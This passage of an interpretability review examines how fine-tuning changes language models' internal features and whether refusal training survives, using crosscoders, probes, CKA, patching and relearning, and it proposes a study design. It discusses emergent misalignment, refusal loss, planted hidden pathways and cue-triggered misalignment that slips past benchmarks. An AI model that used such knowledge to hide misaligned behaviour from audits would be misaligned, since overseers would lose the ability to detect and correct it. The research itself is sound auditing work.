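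The second artefact, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature in two. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature that has a vector of length 1 in each model, or with two features, one for each model, that have a vector of length 1 in that model and 0 in the other. The penalty is the same either way, so the crosscoder may learn a "new" feature and a "lost" one that represent the same concept. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with nearly identical directions. In about 60% of them, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so some pairs may reflect a real change in how the models use a concept.

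To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a supposedly new feature they needed to explain each model's activations, then divided the original model's amount by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 supports calling the feature new, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5.

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. This discourages decoupling, because two half-features take up two places instead of one. The table shows how many features each method labeled as new, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues count as false positives.

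| Fine-tuning | "New" with length penalty | Of these, false | "New" with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma, the 134 remaining features make up less than 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728. Many are easy to interpret, and several concern refusals. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on stereotypes about groups of people. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions feature to the chat model's activations on a question about making cheese, the model began by refusing to explain how. Adding the stereotype feature made it warn about stereotypes before describing the process.

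The number of features counted as new depends on the cut-off. Here, a feature is new if its vector in the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector in the tuned model. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most unequal vector lengths, 301 had a ratio below 0.2, which is a stricter test of presence in the original model than the 0.6 in the table. The crosscoder also affects how many features seem to rotate. In Gemma, 90% of the shared features had nearly the same direction in both models with the length penalty, but only 61% did with BatchTopK. Both crosscoders compared the same two models, so much of the apparent rotation may come from the method.

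A more basic problem is that Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate on different texts, because their ratio uses only the texts on which the feature is active. Suppose a direction is active in the original model on crime reports, and chat training attaches it to harmful requests. A crosscoder feature for those requests would have a ratio near 0, because the original model did not use the direction there. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no supposedly new feature that closely matched the direction of a shared or lost one. This makes it less likely that the 134 are single old features activating on different texts, but they could still be combinations of several old features.

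### Why crosscoders miss small changes

The two zeros in the table suggest that narrower fine-tuning creates no new features, but they could also mean that the method misses small changes. BatchTopK favors shared features because it selects features by their total benefit to both models. As Minder and colleagues point out, a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

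*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested this bias on artificial data where the right answer was known. The two toy models had 2,048 concepts, of which 102 existed in only one model. Crosscoders consistently learned these 102 later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them but usually also produced more false positives.

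Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that its effects are too rare and too weak to reduce the reconstruction error much, so features common to both models fill the limited number of active places. Their solution is to make the crosscoder predict the difference between the two models' activations as well. It adds the loss

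$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary that they reserve for differences. They also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers, since a fine-tuned model's own answers should bring out what training changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three features whose vectors in the tuned model were longest relative to those in the original. They counted a method as successful on a model if steering with a feature changed the model's behavior in the expected way and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier method that designates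 some features as shared succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. This supports the explanation that standard crosscoders miss small changes, so their finding no new features after medical and reasoning training is only weak evidence that none appeared.

The recovered features were probably not new, though. In the emergently misaligned models, one feature increased misaligned answers and another increased refusals. Both had the same effects when Kassem and colleagues added them to the original models. They also trained a model on false baking advice, and steering the original model with the resulting feature made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. So the original model's later layers must already have responded to these directions. But its earlier layers may never have produced them, so fine-tuning could still have created a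 new connection to an old direction.

The lengths of the vectors also suggest old features. Kassem and colleagues divide the length of the tuned model's vector by the sum of both vectors' lengths, so 0.5 again means shared and 1 means new. In a version trained without any of the fine-tuning data, the most extreme value they report is "52.5", presumably a percentage, which would make the tuned vector only about 11% longer than the original. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the values stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so 0.525 is unlikely to be noise, but it is still far from the value of 1 expected for a new feature.

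They also found that the cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors was typically around 0.2, which is harder to interpret. Taken literally, this would mean most features had changed direction, which is implausible after narrow fine-tuning. Measuring the same cosine for the two identical copies would show how much of the difference comes from the method itself.

### Old features in new places

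Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues make the strongest case for repurposing in *Feature Drift* (2026), arguing that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 7–8%. Most of this came from switching to chat text, and only 2–3% from switching to the chat model.

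The SAEs might have transferred well only because the two models' activations were similar. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens where the activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAEs still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, although only 10% to 50% of the active features were common to both models. This low overlap may exaggerate the change, because the SAEs keep only the 100 strongest features. If an SAE kept only one feature and two features scored 1.00 and 0.99, a shift of 0.02 could replace one with the other. Adding random noise to the base model's activations, equal in size to the difference between the two models, would show how much overlap to expect without fine-tuning.

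Their refusal test is more directly about safety. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 SAE features that increased most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. The two sets shared only five features. They then combined the features within each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| | 64 features chosen in the chat model | 64 features chosen in the base model |
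|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing the approximation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding the approximation | about 50% | under 5% |

Before any removal, all the answers to harmful prompts were safe. Old features chosen in the chat model can therefore control refusal, which is good causal evidence that safety training reused them.

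Safety training may still have created something new. A cosine of 0.51 means that the approximation contains only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% could be noise, old features outside the set of 64, or something new. The comparison between the two sets is also confounded, because the chat model's prompts used its chat template and the base model's did not. Running the base model on prompts with the template would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

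Even if the old SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly, whether the activation contains a new feature depends on how "new" is defined. Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a new concept along (0.6, 0.8). The SAE rebuilds it perfectly as 0.6 of one feature plus 0.8 of the other, so a researcher would see two repurposed features. A real dictionary has far more features than the activation space has dimensions, so old features can approximate almost any new direction if enough of them are active. Calling such a combination a new feature seems reasonable if later layers respond to it in a way that the individual features don't explain.

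### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace that researchers can read without a feature dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret this difference, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

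For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns. For another model, which had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the most likely predicted word was "cat".

The researchers gave these clues to GPT-5, which could also ask each pair of models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The trace was still readable when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model, even though that comparison also includes the much larger changes from chat training.

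The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the training data became worse in all three models tested. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them, as we would expect if the trace were overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing other directions was disruptive too.

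Mixing 4,000 varied, unrelated documents into an original training set of 40,000 substantially weakened the trace. With equal numbers of original and unrelated documents, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why its trace weakened. Fine-tuning in the style of ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

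The readable trace therefore comes mostly from uniform data, and it looks more like an amplified old feature than a new one. The differences translate into ordinary words, so they probably lie along directions that the model already used for those topics. The Delta-Crosscoder results may not generalize to other models, because Kassem and colleagues used the same four kinds of narrowly fine-tuned models, whose strong traces may have made the changes easier to find. Repeating their test on models trained with mixed data would show whether the method also works without such traces.

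### What a dictionary can and cannot detect

The table shows how each kind of change would appear if the dictionaries worked ideally.

| Change | Crosscoder | SAE from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | shared, with a longer tuned vector | the same feature, but stronger |
| Repurposed | may look new | an old feature active on different prompts |
| Rotated | shared, but with two different directions | the old feature weakens and others appear |
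| New | new | a combination of old features, or unexplained error |
| Lost | exists only in the original | the feature stops activating |

A fixed dictionary is best at detecting amplification. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) correctly argues that a fixed SAE is a reliable instrument because any change in its output must come from the model, but the old features may describe that change poorly. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tune the dictionary along with the model, so its vectors can follow a rotation. Large rotations are possible, at least in vision models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that fine-tuning CLIP changed the basis of its representations as well as the strength of its features.

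Researchers can easily miss repurposing if they look only at a feature's average strength. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on 10% of prompts, for an average of 0.2. Doubling its strength raises the average to 0.4, and so does making it active on twice as many prompts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also tracks how often each feature is active, which separates these two cases. But if the feature becomes active on a different 10% of prompts at the same strength, neither its average nor its frequency changes, so researchers have to compare the prompts that activate it.

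Some changes are missing from the dictionary. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's, then restored parts of the original activations to see how much of the chat model's normal behavior returned. Over full answers, restoring everything the crosscoder captured closed 59% of the gap from the model's normal predictions, and restoring only what it missed closed slightly more. On the first few words of the answer, the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap, which is encouraging for research on refusals because they usually begin in those words.

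Lost features have received the least attention. BatchTopK found only five in Gemma's chat training, compared with 134 new ones, but this probably understates the losses because the chat model has larger activations overall, which lengthens its vectors and makes features look newer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that training a model to reason suppressed some of the base model's features and repurposed others. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how to follow a feature's decoder vector through successive rounds of training, which would show whether the feature fades gradually or disappears at once.

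For accidental vulnerability, the most useful comparison would be between a chat model and a version of it that stopped refusing after training on Alpaca. A lost harm feature would have a long vector in the first model and a short one in the second. However, Cao and colleagues found the largest loss at the last formatting token before the answer, and such tokens are rare in ordinary training text. A crosscoder trained mostly on web pages would be unlikely to learn a feature for that position, so researchers would need to train it on many chat prompts that include the template.

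## How to test for restructuring

Two probes and a few patches identify what fine-tuning changed in the three-number example, but each of these tests can give a wrong answer in a real model. Researchers have found many ways the tests fail by running them on models or data where the right answer was already known.

### Probes and their controls

A probe trained on the original model shows whether the fine-tuned model still encodes harm in the same place, while a probe refitted to the fine-tuned model shows whether harm is readable at all. But a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labeling, regardless of what the activations encode.

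Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read parts of speech from its activations. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task shows little about ELMo. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

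A similar control for harmful requests would give every topic a random label, so requests about cars might count as "harmful" and requests about gardening as "harmless". But selectivity is only a rough guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked least selective on a control task but most selective by another comparison.

A selective probe can still succeed just by detecting particular words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether language models could distinguish German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Probes on the models' activations did this well, but so did a classifier that only counted words. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors a model starts from before its first layer, did about as well as probes on deep layers. Harmful requests also tend to contain characteristic words, so a refitted probe might detect those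 words in a model that no longer represents harm. Pairs such as "how to kill a process" and "how to kill a person" would make a better test, because both contain "kill".

An old probe can also fail for several reasons. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), an old probe stopped flagging harmful answers because the activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted toward the harmless side of its threshold, though the two groups were still separable. To avoid mistaking such a shift for restructuring, Laubrock standardizes each model's activations with that model's own averages before applying the other model's probe. The test then checks only whether the separating direction changed.

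The direction can change in ways other than a rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Correcting for rotation undid only about half of the drift, and undoing the rest also required stretching or shearing the activation space. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that old probes can survive a measurable rotation. Measuring the rotation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the old probe directly.

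### Similarity scores

CKA compares whole sets of activations without asking what they encode. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same prompts, one prompt per row and with the averages subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

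The directions with the most variance dominate CKA. Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, style with variance 10 and harm with variance 1. Deleting the harm direction leaves CKA at $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995. Raising helpfulness by the same amount on every prompt leaves CKA at exactly 1, because CKA subtracts the average activations, which removes the change.

CKA can also miss damaging changes in real models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted the directions with the least variance from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and used a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They compared the CKA distance between the original and reduced layers with the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The deletions produced the larger distance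 only after 97% of the directions were gone, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving a single activation far enough from the rest can lower CKA drastically. Moving one of two classes further from the boundary between them can do the same, even though the same classifier still separates them perfectly. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), displacing 2% of the data points far enough brought CKA close to zero. So neither a high nor a low CKA shows whether safety survived fine-tuning.

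Ding and colleagues had better results with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. This distance exceeded the baseline after 85% of the directions were gone, when accuracy had fallen to 70%. It still ignores rotation by design, but comparing it with the distance before the rotation would show how much of a model's drift is rotation.

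### Patching in both directions

Patching activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one tests whether they are enough to restore refusals. Patching in the other direction tests whether the fine-tuned model's activations are enough to stop the original model from refusing. Researchers need to run both tests at every layer, with all token positions included, because a patch near the output restores refusals wherever the damage occurred.

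Laubrock comes close to this, patching in both directions between versions of the same model at 12 layers and several sets of positions. Supervised fine-tuning had made two models worse at judging who wrote a text. From the middle layers onward, patching activations at the tokens after the text transferred this change between versions, but patching at the text itself did not. Yet when Laubrock stitched the early layers of one version to the late layers of the other, the results showed that the weights responsible were in the early layers. The weights that cause a change can therefore be far from the activations where the change is easiest to see.

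Stitching also helps with the harmless rotation, in which the harm signal moves and later layers follow it. Let $m(e, l)$ be the refusal margin of a model with early layers $e$ and late layers $l$, each either original ($o$) or tuned ($t$). *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses a difference of differences to test whether a change in the late layers depends on changes in the early ones. For refusals, this is

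$$I = \big[m(t,t) - m(t,o)\big] - \big[m(o,t) - m(o,o)\big].$$

In the three-number example, the harmless rotation gives $I = [1 - (-1)] - [-1 - 1] = 4$. Both complete models refuse the harmful request, and both hybrids comply. For the four changes that broke refusal, $I$ is zero. A developer who patched in only one direction could mistake the harmless rotation for rerouting, because in both cases the original activations fail to produce a refusal.

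How a test scores the model's answer also matters. Guo and colleagues scored only the first token. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores its patches by the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected answer. This measure covers the whole answer and depends less on stock openings such as "I'm sorry".

### Illusions in narrow patches

Patching a whole layer cannot distinguish amplification from loss or rotation, so researchers also patch single directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use.

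Patching can make a direction seem to carry the harm signal when it doesn't. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, although the model would refuse if it rose to 1. We patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a harmful prompt with activation $(2, 0)$ into a harmless one with $(0, 0)$. The patch adds the difference between the two projections, $\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which gives $(1, 1)$. The model now refuses because the second number is 1, even though neither number influences refusals in normal use.

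Makelov and colleagues found real examples and argued that they should be common inside MLP layers. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

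Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide some evidence on how often patches succeed for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could be activated by patches, so they knew which patches had succeeded this way. When they used optimization to find the best direction to patch, 81% to 100% of the successful patches on one task worked through certain kinds of planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on abnormal activity in later layers. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only after Liu and Chen prevented the optimizer from using the genuine direction. Their test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

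This suggests that the illusion is mainly a risk for directions found by optimization. A direction computed beforehand, such as the difference between average harmful and harmless activations, is less likely to produce it. Patches can still produce activations that would never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many methods. Checking how unusual the patched activation looks is not enough to identify patches that work for the wrong reason. In Liu and Chen's experiments on pronouns, two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying them.

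### Relearning compared with a model that never learned

Quick relearning is evidence of survival only if a model that never had the behavior learns it more slowly. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, made this comparison for factual knowledge. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, then made them forget some of these facts. A control model learned the other facts but never the forgotten ones. In other models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during the forgetting, so the facts had to remain in those layers' activations.

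The models with frozen layers answered questions about the forgotten people roughly as badly as the control, but probes and relearning distinguished them from it. To test relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half, so the retraining never supplied the test answers.

Kaleem then applied both tests to two ordinary unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. In Qwen3-0.6B, probes found no more trace of the facts than in the control, but relearning was much faster. On a scale where the control scores 0 and the model that retains the facts scores 1, NPO models scored 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning, and the RMU model scored 3.2. Even a refitted linear probe can therefore miss something that helps relearning. A score above 1 also shows that relearning speed doesn't measure how much survived, since a model can't retain more of the facts after unlearning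 than the model that retains all of them.

The result can depend on the retraining data. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that editing had suppressed came back within one to three steps of training on data that contained it, but training on such data risks teaching the model the answer. Fifty steps on related text without the secret did not bring it back, although a probe could still read it, so a test that uses only related text can miss knowledge that is still there.

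For refusals, the best compromise is probably to retrain on some categories of harmful request, such as weapons, and test on others, such as fraud. The control would be a chat model trained from the same base model on data with every refusal removed. If retraining restores refusals in the fine-tuned model no faster than it produces them in the control, there is little sign that any of the original safety training survived. Researchers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since a model can learn to refuse everything in a few steps.

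### Gradients at matched likelihood

Gradients and curvature also depend on how likely a model is to refuse, so a comparison must use either requests that both models are equally likely to refuse or the gradient of the refusal margin.

In the three-number example, the gradient of the margin can distinguish changes in the activations from changes in how the model uses them. The gradient for the weights that produce the three numbers is proportional to $(a, -b, c)$. Rerouting changes this vector from $(1, -1, 0)$ to $(0, -1, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.71 between the two, while amplification, loss and rotation leave it unchanged. The gradient for the output weights is (harm, −helpfulness, third). Rerouting does not change this gradient, but its cosine with the original is 0.87 under amplification, 0.45 under loss and 0.20 under rotation.

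The first comparison is more useful because it tests for rerouting without a patch. The second adds little to the probes, since it measures the activations again. In a real model the two are less cleanly separated, because normalization and attention make the gradient at an early layer depend on the later activations as well as the weights. A change in that gradient's direction would therefore be weak evidence of rerouting by itself, but it would be a reason to patch.

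### What each explanation predicts

The table applies these tests to a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. "Rotation" means the harm signal has moved to a direction that later layers do not use. "Artefact" means the reported change comes from the judge or the scoring threshold. Both patches go from the original model into the fine-tuned one at a middle layer, and the harm-only patch copies only the strength of the harm direction. † marks a result that at least one other explanation also predicts.

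| Explanation | Old probe | Refitted probe | CKA | Full patch | Harm-only patch | Relearning | Gradient on earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | finds harm † | finds harm † | near 1 † | still complies | still complies † | fast † | turns |
| Amplification | finds harm † | finds harm † | near 1 † | refuses † | still complies † | fast † | same † |
| Loss | fails † | fails | near 1 † | refuses † | refuses † | no faster than control | same † |
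| Rotation | fails † | finds harm † | near 1 † | refuses † | refuses † | fast † | same † |
| Artefact | finds harm † | finds harm † | near 1 † | nothing to restore | nothing to restore | nothing to relearn | same † |

Every explanation in the table predicts the same CKA result, so CKA cannot distinguish between them. Identifying amplification or rotation takes a combination of results. Amplification is the likely cause if a full patch restores refusals but a harm-only patch does not, and rotation is if the old probe fails but a refitted one succeeds. If answer length is responsible, the internal change may still be real, and only training on data with matched answer lengths can reveal the cause.

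For emergent misalignment, the test uses a persona direction instead of a helpfulness direction. If fine-tuning only amplified this direction, returning it to its original strength should make the answers normal again.

These predictions are for pure cases at one layer and one token position. The models Cao and colleagues tested fitted different explanations at different token positions, so a study has to report results separately for each layer and token position.

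### A study that could separate them

OLMo 2 7B would be a good model for such a study. Its developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training along with the data, so researchers could build the control that never learned to refuse. They would fine-tune the final chat model on six datasets:

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | may cause emergent misalignment |
| Educational code | same answers, different requests |
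| Secure code | same requests, harmless answers |
| Alpaca | harmless data that often weakens refusals |
| Alpaca with length-matched answers | shows the effect of answer length |
| Medical exam questions | harmless specialist data that mostly leaves refusals intact |

The fifth dataset would keep Alpaca's requests but use answers as long as those in the medical data, with the same total number of answer tokens. Insecure code misaligns many open models only weakly, so a pilot run should check whether it misaligns OLMo 2 enough for the test. If it does not, bad medical advice could replace the insecure code, with correct medical advice as the control.

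Researchers would train the model on each dataset with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For every run, they would also make a control by changing the original model's weights by the same amount in random directions. They can do this by multiplying the fine-tuning change to each weight matrix by random rotations on both sides, which preserves the change's size and rank. If refusals drop as much in the controls as in the fine-tuned models, the content of the training data does not explain the drop.

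Researchers should save checkpoints often at the start of fine-tuning, for example after 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps, because Cao and colleagues found that much of the internal change happened within the first 25. If they compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same step, any difference could come from the method or from the amount of damage each has done by then. Kaleem avoids a similar problem by comparing models at the first checkpoint where forgetting and remaining ability both fall within a range fixed beforehand. Researchers could likewise compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at checkpoints with equal harmful compliance and similar MMLU scores.

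The tests need to be calibrated on models where the answer is known. One set of fine-tunes would train only the upper half of the network, so the activations at the midpoint could not change. Another would train only the lower half, leaving later layers to respond to those activations as they did before. If a test gives the same result for both sets, it can't distinguish rerouting from a change in representation.

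Every patch along a chosen direction also needs random directions for comparison. For steering, Laubrock used 100 random directions with the same step length, half drawn from the directions in which activations vary most and half from differences between random groups of texts. If the chosen direction has a larger effect than all 100, the p-value is 1/101.

Researchers should measure behavior on several benchmarks. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, average refusal rates over seven, because results can differ between benchmarks even within one model family. They separately score refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming.

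The researchers should publish numerical predictions before training. They might, for example, count a result as rerouting at the middle layer if both probes keep at least 90% of their original separation and the full patch restores less than a quarter of the lost refusal margin. They would use the calibration models to check whether such thresholds are sensible.

### How many prompts and how many runs

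The largest rise in *Accidental Vulnerability* after harmless training was from 13.8% to 18.8% under one attack, with 80 requests. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it is real) at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.138 \times 0.862 + 0.188 \times 0.812)}{(0.188 - 0.138)^2} \approx 850$$

prompts. With 80, the chance is only about 14%.

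This formula treats the two sets of prompts as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and counting how many answers change usually requires fewer prompts. If 6% of the answers become harmful and 1% become safe, about 220 prompts are enough. If 10% become harmful and 5% become safe, about 470 are needed. With either method, paraphrases of the same request should count as one prompt, because a model is likely to treat them alike.

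Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues found a typical spread of 5 points across three random seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two datasets takes at least six runs on each. Six datasets and two training methods would therefore require at least 72 runs. This is a rough estimate that does not account for large differences between models.

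### What behavioral tests can miss

A model can pass all of these benchmarks even if fine-tuning has changed its behavior on other prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models that behaved almost normally on ordinary prompts but showed an unwanted trait when a prompt contained a particular cue from the training data. In one experiment the trait was misalignment, and on ordinary prompts its rate stayed close to that of the untrained model. The effect also depended on the training set as a whole, so testing a model trained on only part of the data could have missed it.

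Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and an image classifier, and constructed the data themselves, so their results do not show how often this happens by accident. They do show that a model can get a good average score despite a real change. If a model gives no harmful answers to 850 prompts, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.35%, but the result gives no such bound for prompts with a cue that the test never included.

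Internal tests have the same weakness. A probe or a patch covers only the prompts researchers choose, and a conditional behavior may leave the activations on those prompts almost unchanged. Researchers should therefore include prompts that imitate the training data in format, system prompt and topic, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the educational control. Searching for unknown cues is much harder, and no list of test prompts can rule them all out.

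### When the weights are closed

Outsiders without access to a model's weights or activations cannot run probes, CKA, patching or gradient comparisons. They can still test behavior. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, they can also run most of the training comparisons, including the educational and length-matched controls, different seeds and relearning tests. The relearning results would be hard to interpret because the service is unlikely to offer a version of the model that never had safety training.

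Token probabilities provide more information than the answers alone. In Kaleem's GPT-2 experiments, the control model, which had never learned a person's birth city, gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9. Models that had unlearned the city gave it averages between −28 and −46, far lower than ignorance would explain. Part of the drop came from general damage to the models. The test needs a matched control, and it can show that training lowered the probability of an answer but not whether the model still has the knowledge.

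Outsiders can also ask a model for graded judgments. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models decide whether short messages came from a person or an AI and rate their confidence. None labeled more than 16% of the AI messages correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Outsiders could likewise ask a fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests to rate the harmfulness of both harmful and harmless requests. If its ratings still separate the two, it has not lost the distinction. Otherwise, it may have lost the distinction or only the ability to report it, and outsiders could not tell which.
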